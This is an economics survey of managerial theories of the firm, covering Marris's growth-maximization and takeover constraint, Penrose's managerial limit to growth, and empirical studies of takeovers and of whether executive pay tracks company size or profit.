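Large shareholdings by managers also weaken the constraint. Morck and colleagues, in *Management ownership and market valuation*, cite a 1979 report that no firm in which insiders owned over 30 per cent had ever been acquired in a hostile takeover. The constraint therefore applies best to managers with small stakes, the kind Marris was writing about.

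### Wages, interest and taxes

Solow (1971), in *Some Implications of Alternative Criteria for the Firm*, compared how firms with different goals would respond to changes in wages, interest and taxes. The worked example shows why it is hard for an outsider to infer the managers' goal from such responses. Solow also doubted that the question of what a firm maximizes would ever have a simple answer, because the departments and committees of a large firm may have conflicting aims, and even managers who agree may be content with rules of thumb.

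| Change | Growth of value-maximizing firm | Growth of growth-maximizing firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25% | 6.0% |
| Higher wages cut the return on capital by one point | 1.1% | 3.7% |
| Owners require 11% instead of 10% | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| The government takes 10% of profit | 0.9% | 3.2% |

Both firms grow more slowly with each of these changes. The figures for the growth-maximizing firm are for a takeover constraint fixed at 1.05, although each change would also lower what a raider could get out of the company. If the constraint fell by the same amount as the raider's valuation, growth would still slow, to between 5.2 and 5.4 per cent.

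As in Baumol's growth model, a rise in overhead is no better a test than a rise in wages, because it also slows both firms. The two firms differ in how fast they grow to begin with, but to use that difference, an outsider would have to know what growth rate maximizes the particular firm's value, and even the managers may not know that.

Wood's updated theory suggests a more useful test: watching profit margins when a firm's market starts to grow faster. A growth-maximizing firm that is short of funds needs a wider margin to pay for more capacity. Owners who control a firm with plenty of funds would prefer a narrower margin, to win a larger share of the now more valuable market.

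Suppose that a firm's sales would grow at 7 per cent with no profit margin, and that a margin of m (as a fraction of sales) lowers this growth rate by 3m². Owners who require a 10 per cent return and want the highest present value of gross profits choose a margin of 10 per cent. If the market improves and growth at zero margin rises to 8 per cent, they cut the margin to 8.2 per cent. Growth-maximizing managers who need one point of margin to finance each point of growth would respond to the same improvement by raising their margin from 5.9 to 6.7 per cent.

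The test can fail in a fast-growing, competitive market, where the owners' preferred margin may be too low to finance their preferred growth. They then have to settle for the growth they can finance, and Wood shows that their firm ends up with the same kind of outcome as a growth-maximizing one. He suggests looking at debt to tell the two kinds of firm apart, because shareholders worry less than managers about the risks of borrowing.

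### From one firm to an economy

A single firm can grow by taking customers from its rivals, but firms cannot all grow this way at once. Blattner's *Corporate Finance and Income Distribution in a Growing Economy* describes Marris's attempt to join his theory to a model of the whole economy. Marris wanted to show how economic growth might result from dealings between corporate managers and private investors in the capital market.

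Odagiri carried this further in his 1981 book. He began with the single firm, and the chapter *The value and growth of the firm* derives the trade-off between v and g from the firm's policies instead of assuming it. He then modelled an economy with a limited number of management-controlled corporations, whose shares are the only wealth households can hold. The corporations spend on research to raise labour productivity, which lets them expand together even if the number of workers does not increase. Through this spending, managers' taste for growth can make the whole economy grow. Odagiri concluded that managers' preferences and working environment are important causes of economic growth, and argued that Japanese conditions push managers toward growth more strongly than American ones do.

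Wood used Marris's theory for a different purpose, to explain the share of profits in national income. In his 1975 book, he took the economy's growth rate as largely given and asked how much profit firms need to finance it. Suppose each extra unit of annual output requires two units of investment, and output grows by 3 per cent a year. Investment then takes 6 per cent of output. If outsiders supply a fifth of the money, firms must supply the remaining 4.8 per cent of output themselves. If they retain 60 per cent of profit, they need profits equal to 8 per cent of output. If shareholders insisted on larger dividends and reduced retention to 50 per cent, profits would have to rise to 9.6 per cent of output, at the expense of wages.

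The same reasoning implied that firms pass on the full amount of a profits tax, because they still need the same amount after tax to pay for their investment. Wood now accepts that recent evidence contradicts this. Governments have cut corporation taxes over time, which should have lowered the profit share if firms had been passing the taxes on, but the share has risen. He thinks that shareholders have gained control of more companies since the 1970s, and that many of these companies earn more than they need to finance their investment. His explanation limits how far Marris's theory applies today, but leaves open whether the theory was right about the companies of the 1960s.

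### Takeovers in practice

If the takeover constraint works as Marris thought, the companies that raiders buy should be those whose managers pushed growth too far. Cleasby expected such a company to combine fast growth with low profit and to have a low valuation ratio, heavy debts and a high retention ratio or unusually rapid borrowing.

Ajit Singh tested the idea of takeovers as natural selection on several hundred British quoted companies, in a 1971 book and again in an article, *Take-Overs, Economic Natural Selection, and the Theory of the Firm* (1975). *Takeovers after Takeovers* (Cosh and Hughes, 2008) reviews his results and the British studies that followed. The acquired companies were on average smaller, less profitable and slower-growing than the survivors, and had lower valuation ratios. But the two groups overlapped so much that these averages were of little use for predicting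 whether a company would be acquired. For the years 1967 to 1970, classifying a company by profitability alone carried a 46 per cent chance of error, only slightly better than random guessing.

Size distinguished the two groups better than profitability did. Singh concluded that an unprofitable company could protect itself better by growing than by becoming more profitable, and that buying other companies might be the quickest way to grow. This is a bigger problem for Marris's model than a weak takeover threat would be. In the model, excessive growth lowers the share price and exposes managers to takeover, whereas Singh's conclusion implies that managers may become safer by expanding at the owners' expense.

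The acquired companies also don't fit Cleasby's profile in one important respect. Hughes reviewed 13 studies of British takeovers between 1955 and 1986 and found that the acquired companies were always less dynamic than the control groups, though the difference was not always statistically significant. The threat may work so well that managers of fast-growing companies limit growth in time to avoid being taken over. But in that case, we can learn little from the acquired companies' records about how strong the threat is.

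Later research by Dickerson and colleagues, which Cosh and Hughes also describe, complicates Singh's advice. They followed 2,839 British companies from 1948 to 1970 and estimated how dividends and investment, among other factors, affected the chance that a company that had survived so far would be taken over. Higher dividends and higher investment each lowered that chance, but the effect of dividends was about three times as large, even after counting the protection a company gained by growing through investment. Managers who wanted to stay independent therefore did better to pay out a spare pound than to invest it, as Marris would expect.

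Growth by acquisition, by contrast, reduced the risk of takeover. Dickerson and colleagues later found that companies that had made an acquisition were 27 per cent less likely to become targets themselves in 1948–70, and 32 per cent less likely in 1975–90, mainly because they were now larger. But the acquisitions left shareholders worse off. Across 1,143 acquisitions between 1948 and 1977, the acquirers' rate of return fell by about 4 percentage points, compared with an average of 16.5 per cent for companies that made none.

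The best evidence for Marris concerns the valuation ratio. Douglas Kuehn studied British takeovers in the 1960s. He assumed that the critical ratio differs from firm to firm for reasons a researcher cannot observe, so the probability of takeover should rise gradually as the valuation ratio falls. His results fitted this pattern well. In the United States, J. W. Bartley and C. M. Boardman published a 1986 comparison of takeover targets with a matched sample of other firms. They valued each firm's assets at replacement cost rather than original cost, which inflation had made badly out of date. The level of the valuation ratio was in effect the only measure that clearly separated targets from the other firms. *The Classic Marris Model* calls the relationship between the ratio and takeover robust.

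These findings are compatible with Singh's, since he also found lower valuation ratios on average among firms that were taken over. A low ratio can make a takeover more likely and still be a poor predictor of which company will be taken over next. Ratios are also harder to interpret because investors bid up share prices when they expect a takeover. If investors saw an even chance that someone would pay 1,225 for the growth-maximizing firm in the example, its market value would be about 1,138 instead of 1,050, and its higher valuation ratio would understate the risk of a takeover.

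Hostile bids provide some further support. Cosh and Guest studied 65 hostile and 139 friendly British takeovers from 1985 to 1996, and found that profitability rose significantly after the hostile ones but did not change after the friendly ones. The short-term profit of hostile targets had also fallen in the year before, although their earlier profitability had been ordinary. Raiders thus seem to respond more to recent bad results than to years of steady but unprofitable expansion, which the takeover constraint was supposed to restrain. On this evidence, the threat is real, but managers of large companies have more freedom than a single critical ratio such as 1.05 suggests.

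### Testing the trade-off

Companies that grow faster often earn higher profits too. This does not refute Marris's central claim, because companies have different opportunities. In the worked example, a value-maximizing firm grows at 2.25 per cent and earns 11.75 per cent on its capital. If a second firm with better products could earn 14 per cent while standing still, it would maximize its value by growing at 5.5 per cent, and would earn 12.5 per cent. The second firm grows faster and earns more than the first, even though either firm would become less profitable if it grew faster.

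Growth affects profit through the cost of winning new customers, while profit affects growth through the supply of finance. A simple comparison of growth and profit mixes these effects. John Cubbin and Dennis Leech addressed this in 1986 by estimating Marris's model as a set of simultaneous equations. This method can separate the two relationships if something shifts one but not the other. For instance, a change in how readily banks lend would alter the growth a firm can finance without altering what its customers will buy.

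Hiller (1978), in *Long‐Run Profit Maximization*, used a more direct test. He estimated the return that large American industrial corporations earned on their additional investment, firm by firm and year by year, and compared it with several measures of the cost of capital. The return on additional investment is a better test than the average return, which can look healthy even after a firm has grown too fast. Hiller found substantial and prolonged overinvestment, and concluded that his results supported the growth theory over profit maximization. His results are some of the stronger evidence for Marris, although managers who were too optimistic about their projects would also have overinvested.

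Wood, drawing on a survey by Marris himself, says that empirical work up to the mid-1980s supports the assumption that firms maximize growth. In his 1972 doctoral thesis, Wood was inclined to think that maximizing the valuation ratio was generally closer to the truth, but in his 1975 book he adopted Marris's assumption with little discussion.

He also cites more recent work by Jordan Melmiès, who finds that competition affects profitability less than standard theory predicts. Melmiès attributes this to growth-maximizing firms setting their margins according to how much investment they have to finance. But Wood's own analysis shows that owner-run firms short of funds do the same, so the finding is clearer evidence of a shortage of finance than of managers' desire for growth.

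### Firms do not grow steadily forever

Marris assumed that a firm picks one growth rate and keeps it for ever, while earning the same return on capital. At 6 per cent a year, the firm in the example would be about 340 times its original size after a century, which few markets could absorb. The assumption also affects the firm's valuation today. About a third of the growth-maximizing firm's value of 1,050 comes from dividends it will pay more than 30 years from now, compared with 11 per cent for the value-maximizing firm.

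Dennis Mueller replaced the steady growth path with a life cycle, which *The Classic Marris Model* describes as a major qualification of Marris's theory. A young firm with good products can grow fast and please its shareholders at the same time. As its markets fill up, its profits become more modest, but managers who want the firm to keep growing keep a rising share of them in the firm.

Suppose the managers in this example insist on 6 per cent growth at every stage of the firm's life, and that the firm is valued at each stage as if current conditions would last. When the firm could earn 14 per cent without growing, the policy costs the owners almost nothing, because the best growth rate for them is 5.5 per cent. When the return without growth is 12 per cent, the policy costs them 14 per cent of the firm's value. Once that return has fallen to 10 per cent, the owners would be best off with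 no growth at all, and the policy costs them 45 per cent of the firm's value. A researcher who pooled young and mature companies could easily miss this conflict between managers and owners.

Baker (1979), in *Growth and Valuation in 'Managerial' Theory*, dropped the assumption of steady growth in a different way. In his model, managers look far ahead, choose rules for deciding which investments to make, and see the future as a range of possible dividend paths, some more likely than others. Under these conditions, he found no general reason for managers to feel a conflict between what they want and what they believe investors want. But they could be wrong about what investors want, which suggests that they may expand a company beyond the point that suits its owners without seeing themselves as choosing growth over value.

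## What did Penrose say limits the growth of a firm?

Edith Penrose's central idea in *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* was that fast growth overstretches a firm's managers. In the later models of Baumol and Marris, this is partly why a firm's return on capital falls as it grows faster. The idea applies equally to firms that maximize value and firms that maximize growth.

Penrose wrote the book for a research project on the growth of firms that Machlup helped run at Johns Hopkins University. She spent the summer of 1954 at the Hercules Powder Company, a large American chemical maker. Langlois (2024), in *Edith Penrose*, traces her theory to this inside view of how a corporation makes decisions. The existing theory of the firm had been little help to her. Pitelis (2009), in *Edith Penrose’s ‘The Theory of the Growth of the Firm’*, explains that it treated growth as a larger output of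 the same products and gave a firm no reason to grow past its best size, the output at which its average cost was lowest.

### Unused services

Penrose defined a firm as a collection of productive resources under a single administration. The resources include machines, buildings and people, and most can provide several services. A chemist, for example, can improve an existing product or develop a new one. Kor and Mahoney (2004) note that two firms with the same resources typically get different services from them because their managers use the resources differently.

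A firm nearly always has some unused services, because resources come in indivisible units. Suppose a production machine makes 300 units a day, a packing machine packs 400, and a truck delivers 500. The smallest output that fully uses all three types of equipment is 6,000 units a day, from 20 production machines, 15 packing machines and 12 trucks. A firm that sells only 300 units a day leaves its packing machine idle a quarter of the time and its truck 40 per cent empty. It could pack and deliver a second product at little extra cost. But to make that product it has to buy more resources, which also come in indivisible units, so it soon has other unused services. Langlois likens the process to assembling a large jigsaw puzzle, in which the pieces a firm already holds determine where it can easily add more.

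During the Second World War, Hercules developed a cellulose gum to replace a lubricant that had become unavailable. The company was sure the gum had other uses but did not know what they were, so it placed an advertisement in the trade press challenging potential customers to find some. Companies were soon buying the gum for a wide variety of products.

Penrose concluded that demand for a firm's present products does not limit its growth in the long run, because the firm can use its people and equipment to make something else. This argument is less convincing for a firm whose skills suit only a shrinking industry. She did recognize that a firm needs real competence in a technology before it can build a new business on it. In a lecture published in 1985, she conceded that her theory was limited in its treatment of consumer demand and capital markets, and praised Marris's work on both.

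A firm with idle services can enter a new line of business more cheaply than an outsider could. Penrose called this an economy of growth. It differs from an economy of size because the firm does not have to be large to benefit, and may be no cheaper to run once it has expanded. Idle services, such as those of an unused truck, lead to growth only if a manager thinks of a use for them. Pattit, Pattit and Spender (2024), in *Edith T. Penrose*, stress that she saw growth as the result of managers' decisions, and that she had criticized other economists in 1952 for comparing firms to living organisms.

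### The managerial limit

Penrose argued that even if firms always have a reason to expand, the supply of managers who know the firm limits how fast they can do so. A company can hire an able manager, but not one who already knows how its factories work or which colleagues to consult. Mahoney, in *50th Anniversary of Penrose (1959)*, summarizes her point that a management team is more than a collection of individuals because its members have learned to work together. They can only learn this inside the firm, and it takes time.

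Existing managers therefore have to spend time both planning an expansion and recruiting and training the people who will help run the larger business. Once the new business is running, they no longer have to spend time planning it, and the newcomers have gained experience. The firm can then plan another expansion with more experienced managers than before.

Suppose a firm has 100 managers and needs 80 of them to run its present business. Planning for and training each newcomer takes two manager-years. The other 20 managers can then absorb 10 newcomers a year. If the business needs managers in proportion to its size, the firm can grow by 10 per cent a year, and

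maximum growth rate = share of managers free for expansion ÷ manager-years per newcomer = 20% ÷ 2.

If the firm takes on 15 newcomers, training them takes 30 manager-years, so 10 managers have to leave their normal work. That leaves 70 people to do the work of 80, and an eighth of the work of running the existing business goes undone. Customers wait longer for answers, or faults in a factory go unnoticed. This loss of efficiency from expanding too fast is called the Penrose effect. The firm could keep all 80 managers at their posts and train each newcomer less, but it would then have more poorly prepared managers the following year.

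If absorbing a newcomer takes one manager-year instead of two, the firm can take on 20 a year instead of 10. If it still takes two but the business needs only 70 managers to run it, the firm can take on 15. If a firm could copy its experienced managers, so that absorbing them took almost no management time, then money or customers would limit its growth instead.

The limit applies to the firm's rate of growth, not its eventual size. After a year at the maximum rate, the firm in the example has 110 managers. It needs 88 of them to run the larger business, and the other 22 can absorb 11 newcomers. After 25 years at that rate, it has more than 1,000 managers and can take on over 100 new managers a year.

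This conclusion holds only if large firms are no harder to manage than small ones. If the business eventually needed 90 of every 100 managers to run it, the maximum growth rate would fall to 5 per cent, and if it needed all of them, growth would stop. Many economists believed that firms do become harder to manage as they get larger. Penrose questioned whether this happens to firms that adapt their organization as they grow.

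### Profit for the firm's own sake

Penrose equated seeking profit with seeking growth because she thought firms want long-run profit "for the sake of the firm itself", not mainly to pay shareholders. Marris disagreed, and in 1961 he called her treatment of profit and growth "woolly".

Managers seeking profit and managers seeking growth may choose the same investments, depending on how they weigh early profits against later ones. In the worked example of Marris's model, a firm with capital of 1,000 earns 117.5 in its first year if it grows at 2.25 per cent and 102 if it grows at 6 per cent. The faster-growing firm earns more each year from the fifth year onward, and its total profit is higher after nine years. Managers who added up profits over several decades without discounting them would prefer 6 per cent growth, whether they said they wanted profit or growth. The owners would prefer 2.25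 per cent because they discount later dividends at 10 per cent a year.

In her 1985 lecture, Penrose accepted that profit and growth are not equivalent criteria for choosing investments. Pitelis reports that she still defended the assumption that managers generally try to make "as much money as seems practical", because no other assumption led to reasonably general conclusions. Michie and Oughton (2024), in *Edith Penrose's influence on economic analysis, strategic management and political economy*, instead read her as saying that managers do not necessarily share a single goal. In the passage they quote, she argues that any theory of growth must include human motives and decisions, but this does not settle whether most managers have the same motive. Her later defence of the money-making assumption suggests that she thought most of them do.

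Penrose's managers also stop expanding the firm when they run out of experienced colleagues, even if the owners are happy for them to continue, whereas Marris's stop at the takeover constraint. If a shortage of experienced managers keeps growth low, the managers' motives matter less. For example, if the firm in Marris's example could not manage growth of more than 4 per cent, managers who wanted 6 per cent growth would cost its owners only 2 per cent of its value.

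### From managers to adjustment costs

Economists who built mathematical models took up only one part of Penrose's theory, the Penrose effect. *the theory of growth of firm* (2016), a set of blog notes, describes how Baumol and Marris built the effect into their models as an assumption, and how investment theorists later absorbed it into the broader idea of adjustment costs. These are the costs of changing a firm's size rather than running it at a given size. Hirofumi Uzawa used the Penrose effect in a 1969 model of a whole economy's growth.

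In a simple version, which is not Uzawa's own, each unit of new capital costs 1 + 5g, where g is the firm's growth rate. The 1 is the price of the machine or building, and 5g is the cost of disruption and training. For a firm with capital of 1,000:

| Growth rate | New capital | Cost per unit of new capital | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 1.2 | 48 |
| 8% | 80 | 1.4 | 112 |

Doubling the growth rate more than doubles the cost, so firms have a reason to spread out their expansion. On top of the purchase price, adding 200 of capital in one year would cost 200, while adding 100 in each of two years would cost about 95 in total. A firm may therefore respond slowly to a new opportunity even if its managers see it at once and have the money.

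The same formula shows how fast a value-maximizing firm should grow. Faster growth raises the cost of all the capital the firm adds that year, so the last unit costs more than the average one. If an additional unit of capital would raise the firm's value by 1.4, the managers should choose 4 per cent growth, where the last unit also costs 1.4. The valuation ratio is a similar comparison, but for all of the firm's capital instead of the last unit. Adjustment costs thus explain slow growth without any conflict between managers and owners.

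In the formula, the number 5 stays the same however often the firm has expanded, but Penrose argued that managers learn from each expansion, which changes what the firm can do next and how cheaply it can do it. The formula also ignores the direction of growth, so a chemical company would face the same cost whether it opened another chemical plant or went into hotels.

Nicolai Foss complained in 1999 that such models let economists treat the Penrose effect as a minor detail in the theory of investment and ignore her criticism of the theory as a whole. Pitelis agrees, arguing that standard theory assumes managers already know their options, whereas in Penrose's theory the firm creates new knowledge as it grows, which nobody can know in advance. The objection is only partly fair, because a modeller could capture some of this learning by letting adjustment costs fall with experience. It would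 be much harder to model a company like Hercules, which did not know what its new gum could be used for.

### Evidence on the Penrose effect

Researchers cannot observe how fast a firm could have grown, so they have had to test the managerial limit indirectly. T. Y. Shen studied the Penrose effect together with economies of scale in a 1970 article on the growth and size distribution of plants. Plants are an awkward unit for testing the limit because a firm can staff a new plant with experienced managers from an old one, so the new plant may grow very fast while the firm as a whole is at its limit.

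Gander (2010), in *The managerial limit to the growth of Firms revisited*, used American occupational statistics for 2003 to 2006 to compare the growth of managerial resources with that of firm size, measured by employment, value added and the value of shipments. He expected managerial resources to grow somewhat faster than size if Penrose was right, and at the same rate if firms grew in a steady state. The results strongly favoured faster growth of managerial resources, which he took as a sign of a managerial limit.

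His interpretation is open to doubt, because the limit can also exist in a steady state. In the example above, managers and the business both grow by 10 per cent a year, and the firm still cannot grow faster without hurting its operations. An increase in managers relative to size might instead mean that businesses were becoming harder to run, or that more employees had managerial jobs for some other reason. A more direct test would be to compare how many managers fast-growing and slow-growing firms employ for their size. In the example, a firm that had stopped expanding could run the same business with 80 managers instead of 100.

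Another approach is to see whether firms slow down after a period of fast growth. Suppose the firm in the example takes on 15 newcomers but spends only 20 manager-years on them, so each is worth two-thirds of a fully trained manager the following year. If the business has grown by 15 per cent, running it takes the equivalent of 92 trained managers. The firm has the equivalent of 110, which leaves 18 for expansion, enough to absorb 9 newcomers. Growth falls from 15 per cent to about 8, below the 10 per cent the firm could have sustained.

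A slowdown alone is weak evidence, however. Growth will probably fall back after an unusually good year, whatever the firm's managers do, and a firm may also slow down because it has already won the easiest customers. It helps to know which firms slow down. Chen, Kang and Butler (2018), in *How does top management team composition matter for continual growth?*, studied listed manufacturers in Taiwan over two consecutive periods. They found that the Penrose effect was more likely in firms whose top managers had similar educations, functional backgrounds and lengths of time on the team. The proportion of executives in charge of particular functions also influenced the growth trend, and may have weakened the effect.

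These findings are stronger evidence for Penrose than a slowdown alone would be, because chance alone would not make growth depend on who the top managers are. But they don't rule out other explanations. For example, a company with a varied management team may also have more varied products, and so be less likely to run out of customers in all its markets at once.

Michie and Oughton suggest that Penrose's theory may help explain why British productivity hardly grew after the financial crisis of 2008, even though output and employment recovered. Firms had hired new staff, who take time to become as productive as experienced ones, and this could account for a few weak years. But new staff eventually gain experience, so the theory explains a decade of stagnation only if firms kept losing experienced people. Michie and Oughton mention that weaker labour protection had made it easier for firms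 to shed such staff.

None of these studies measures how much time new managers take from their colleagues. The two manager-years in the example are an assumption, and at half a manager-year the same firm could grow by 40 per cent a year. The evidence makes it plausible that managers limit growth, but does not show whether a typical firm is near the limit.

### Buying a management team

Penrose recognized that a firm that cannot train managers fast enough can buy a company that already has them. She thought the managerial and technical services a buyer gained from an acquisition were often far more important than getting rid of a competitor or saving the cost of entering a new field. The acquired managers already know their own business and one another.

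Acquired managers do not know the buyer's business, though, so acquisition only partly avoids the limit. Suppose the firm with 100 managers buys a company with 40, and absorbing each of them into the larger organization takes half a manager-year. This occupies all 20 of the buyer's spare managers for a year, and the firm grows by 40 per cent instead of 10. If the two companies had so little in common that each acquired manager took two manager-years to absorb, the firm would grow no faster by buying than by hiring.

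The American conglomerates of the 1960s bought companies in unrelated industries, believing that a good manager could run any business. Lazonick (2020), in *Is the Most Unproductive Firm the Foundation of the Most Efficient Economy?*, says that these conglomerates collapsed in the 1970s and 1980s under their own weight. Their collapse supports Penrose's view that managers' experience is specific to a business, but it does not show that the conglomerates grew too fast. If no management could have run such a mixture of companies well, buying them more slowly would not have helped.

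### Divisions and outside suppliers

Lazonick argues that large companies found a better way past the managerial limit by reorganizing. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many American industrial firms adopted a multidivisional structure, in which each line of business has its own managers and a head office sets strategy for the whole company. The historian Alfred Chandler documented this change in 1962, and his findings agreed closely with Penrose's theory, though he worked independently. Lazonick adds that the structure worked when the divisions shared technology or markets, because senior executives could then understand all of them.

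He also argues that a firm can overcome the managerial limit by accumulating unique capabilities, which its employees develop as they learn together. He is referring to the limit on size in standard theory, where costs rise because a firm has become too large to manage. Learning and separate divisions may well remove that limit. They can also raise the limit on the rate of growth if they free managers from routine work or make newcomers easier to train, but they do not remove it, because somebody still has to plan each new division and prepare people to run it.

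Langlois thinks Penrose's theory reflects the period when she wrote it, when large corporations under salaried managers made many of their own inputs. The economist George Richardson, who built on her work in 1972, paid more attention to how firms coordinate with one another. For example, a gun maker can buy its wooden stocks from another firm under a long-term contract, which lets it sell more guns without training managers to run a woodworking shop.

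The managerial limit therefore applies to the activities that a firm administers itself, so its sales can grow faster if it leaves more of the work to suppliers. The firm still needs people to choose the suppliers and deal with them when things go wrong. Penrose returned to the question late in life, when she was interested in networks of cooperating companies. She thought the firms in such networks keep their identities, but that it often becomes unclear how much each one controls.

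### Room for smaller firms

Penrose concluded from the managerial limit that large firms in a growing economy may be unable to take up every profitable opportunity, even if they could do so more cheaply than anyone else. They will choose the best ones and leave the rest to smaller firms. Suppose the large firms in a market have half of its sales and grow at their limit of 4 per cent a year, while the market grows by 6 per cent. After 20 years the large firms will have more than doubled their sales, but their share will have fallen to about 34 per cent.

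Penrose did not expect this to happen in every industry, because large firms can also keep smaller ones out. When she studied the international oil companies, she was impressed by their record in producing and distributing oil but thought efficiency alone could not explain their dominance. They had also relied on cartels, price wars, mergers and political influence. A firm can use such means to hold on to a market that it could not have filled fast enough by its own growth.

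## Are executives paid for the size of the firm or for its profit?

Baumol thought managers pursue sales partly because their pay depends more on a company's size than on its profitability. Large companies do pay their executives more than small ones, but managers have a financial reason to expand at the owners' expense only if enlarging a company raises their own pay. Most early studies compared different companies, so they provide little evidence about whether an executive's pay rises when the company grows.

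### The early regressions

In 1956 David Roberts found that executive pay rose with company size, and that profit explained little of the remaining variation. Joseph McGuire, John Chiu and Alvar Elbing tested Baumol's idea directly in 1962, using data from 1953 to 1959 on 45 of the 100 largest American industrial corporations. They found a relationship between executives' incomes and sales, but no comparable one with profits.

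These results were hard to interpret because companies with high sales usually have high profits too. If every company made a profit of exactly 10 per cent of sales, paying executives 0.1 per cent of sales or 1 per cent of profit would produce identical salaries, and no regression could distinguish the two rules. Real profit margins vary, so the rules do produce different salaries. But some of this variation comes from a strike or an unusually good year, which a board may ignore when it sets pay. In a regression, pay would then appear to depend on sales, which are steadier than profit, even if the board cared only about normal profit.

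In 1970, Wilbur Lewellen and Blaine Huntsman compared executive pay with sales and profit at 50 large companies, at intervals between 1942 and 1963. They divided all three figures by each company's assets to keep size from dominating the comparison. They found that profit and market value strongly influenced pay, while sales had little or no effect.

This seriously weakened the claim that boards pay for sales, but it did not show that executives' interests matched the owners', because profit in dollars is partly a measure of size. Suppose an executive receives 0.5 per cent of profit, and the company reinvests $100 million at a return of 4 per cent when its owners could earn 10 per cent elsewhere. Profit rises by $4 million a year and the executive's pay by $20,000, but the owners have given up $100 million for a stream of profit worth $40 million.

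### Pay and shareholder wealth

Jensen and Murphy (1990), in *Performance Pay and Top-Management Incentives*, estimated that a chief executive's wealth changed by $3.25 for every $1,000 change in shareholders' wealth. They counted pay, options, shares the executive already owned and the risk of dismissal. Most of the incentive came from owning shares, but most chief executives held only a trivial fraction of their company's stock, and that fraction had fallen over the previous fifty years.

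At this rate, an executive who wastes $10 million of the owners' money on a new headquarters loses $32,500, and a chief executive whose bad acquisition costs shareholders $1 billion loses $3.25 million, which many would find painful. The estimate therefore shows that managers bear a small share of the losses they cause, though they can still have reason to care about them.

Tosi, Werner and colleagues (2000), in *How Much Does Performance Matter?*, combined the results of earlier studies of chief executives' pay. Company size accounted for more than 40 per cent of the variance in total pay, and financial performance for less than 5 per cent, as one would expect if Baumol was right. However, when they looked at changes instead of levels, size accounted for 5 per cent and performance for 4.

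The figures for changes are closer to the choice a manager faces, since he already runs a particular company and can only make it larger or more profitable. In these figures, size explains barely more of the variation in pay than performance does. Neither figure measures how much money a manager would gain, though. Because pay can jump when the board makes a large option grant, size and performance could each have a substantial effect on pay and still explain little of its variation.

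### Why large companies pay more

Large firms could pay their executives more than small firms do without rewarding them for expansion. Suppose one firm is worth $10 billion and another $1 billion, and the better of two managers would add 0.1 per cent more than the other to the value of either firm. Her extra talent is worth $10 million to the large firm but only $1 million to the small one, so the large firm will outbid the small one for her, and she will earn more than the other manager because she is better.

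Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008), built a model of the whole market for chief executives on this reasoning. The largest firm hires the most talented executive, the second largest hires the next, and so on. With the parameter values that they think fit the evidence best,

pay = constant × (size of a reference firm)^(2/3) × (size of the executive's own firm)^(1/3).

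The reference firm is a typical large company, for instance the 250th largest. In any one year, a firm eight times the size of another pays its chief executive twice as much, because pay rises with the cube root of firm size. But if every firm becomes eight times as large, pay rises eightfold, because each firm's rivals can afford to bid more for the same talent.

The differences in talent between chief executives can be tiny. In Gabaix and Landier's calibration, replacing the 250th-ranked chief executive with the top-ranked one would raise the company's value by only 0.016 per cent, yet the top-ranked executive earns over 500 per cent more. In the model, a sixfold rise in the market value of large companies explains the whole sixfold rise in American chief executives' pay between 1980 and 2003.

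In their model, an executive has no incentive to build an empire. His pay depends on how talented the market thinks he is, so he gains nothing by buying another company unless the purchase raises that opinion. If he enlarges the firm but is no more talented than before, the larger firm's board would do better to hire someone else.

They also tested which measure of size best predicts pay, using the 1,000 highest-paid chief executives in each year from 1992 to 2004. The table gives the percentage difference in pay associated with a 1 per cent difference in each measure, among companies in the same industry and year.

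| Measure of size | Used alone | With the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Market value, including debt | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Earnings before interest and taxes | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Sales | 0.21 | −0.08 |

Sales, earnings and market value each predict pay well alone, as the early researchers found. When all three are considered together, only market value has a statistically significant positive effect, and among companies with the same market value and earnings, those with higher sales pay slightly less. This is evidence against sales as the basis of pay, at least in this period. The evidence that boards reward past performance is less clear, because market value also reflects what investors expect of the company and its chief executive. Choosing the sample by pay may also distort the estimates, because it includes a small company only if that company pays unusually well.

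Gabaix and Landier also compared companies with themselves over time. Among the 1,000 largest, when a company's market value doubled, its chief executive's pay was about 20 per cent higher. But this comparison does not distinguish between chief executives who bought other companies and those whose existing business became more valuable, and the company may have changed its chief executive in between.

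*The Growth of Executive Pay* (Bebchuk and Grinstein, 2005) suggests a less efficient market. Pay rose far more between 1993 and 2003 than changes in company size and performance could explain. If pay had kept its 1993 relationship to size and performance, average pay in 2003 would have been only about half its actual level.

The unexplained increase in pay that Bebchuk and Grinstein found conflicts with the matching model less than it seems to. They applied the 1993 relationship between size and pay to later years, but in the model that relationship shifts when all companies grow. With an exponent of one-third on company size, the model predicts that a sixfold increase in size multiplies pay by 1.8 if one company grows alone, but by six if every company does. The increase could also have come from boards becoming more generous to their chief executives, so the rise in pay alone cannot settle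 the dispute.

The matching model fits earlier decades less well. Carola Frydman and Raven Saks found that executive pay grew little from the end of the Second World War to the mid-1970s, although companies grew considerably. Baumol and Marris were writing in this period. Managers' power over their boards also seems to affect pay, since Gabaix and Landier found that pay was about 6 per cent higher where shareholders' rights were one standard deviation weaker than average.

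### What happens to pay after an expansion

Acquisitions provide a better test because they enlarge a company suddenly, usually under the same chief executive. Boards often set pay based on what companies of similar size pay, so a large acquisition can move an executive into a better-paid comparison group.

Bliss and Rosen (2001), in *CEO compensation and bank mergers*, studied American banks from 1986 to 1995, when mergers generally did not improve the banks' relative performance or bring their shareholders unusual gains. Mergers still raised chief executives' pay, mainly by making the banks larger, and pay generally rose even when the merger lowered the acquiring bank's share price. This pattern fits the theories of Baumol and Marris but not a pure matching model.

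*Bank mergers, the market for bank CEOs, and managerial incentives* (2004) reached a more favourable conclusion about mergers among billion-dollar banks in the 1990s, finding that pay rose more after mergers from which investors expected larger gains. This would make sense if boards were paying for skill, or if skill was worth more in the merged bank. The two studies are compatible, since pay may rise after most mergers and rise further after good ones. But executives have little to fear from attempting a bad merger if their pay goes up anyway.

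Evidence from other industries is closer to Bliss and Rosen's. Harford and Li (2007), in *Decoupling CEO Wealth and Firm Performance*, studied acquisitions from 1993 to 2000. In three-quarters of the deals that left the acquiring company's shareholders worse off, the chief executive ended up better off. New grants of shares and options more than made up for what the executives lost on their existing holdings (University of Washington, *CEOs reap financial benefits from mergers regardless of stock performance*, 2007). For example, an executive with $20 million of shares loses $1 million if a bad acquisition lowers the share price by 5 per cent, but comes out ahead if the board then grants him another $3 million.

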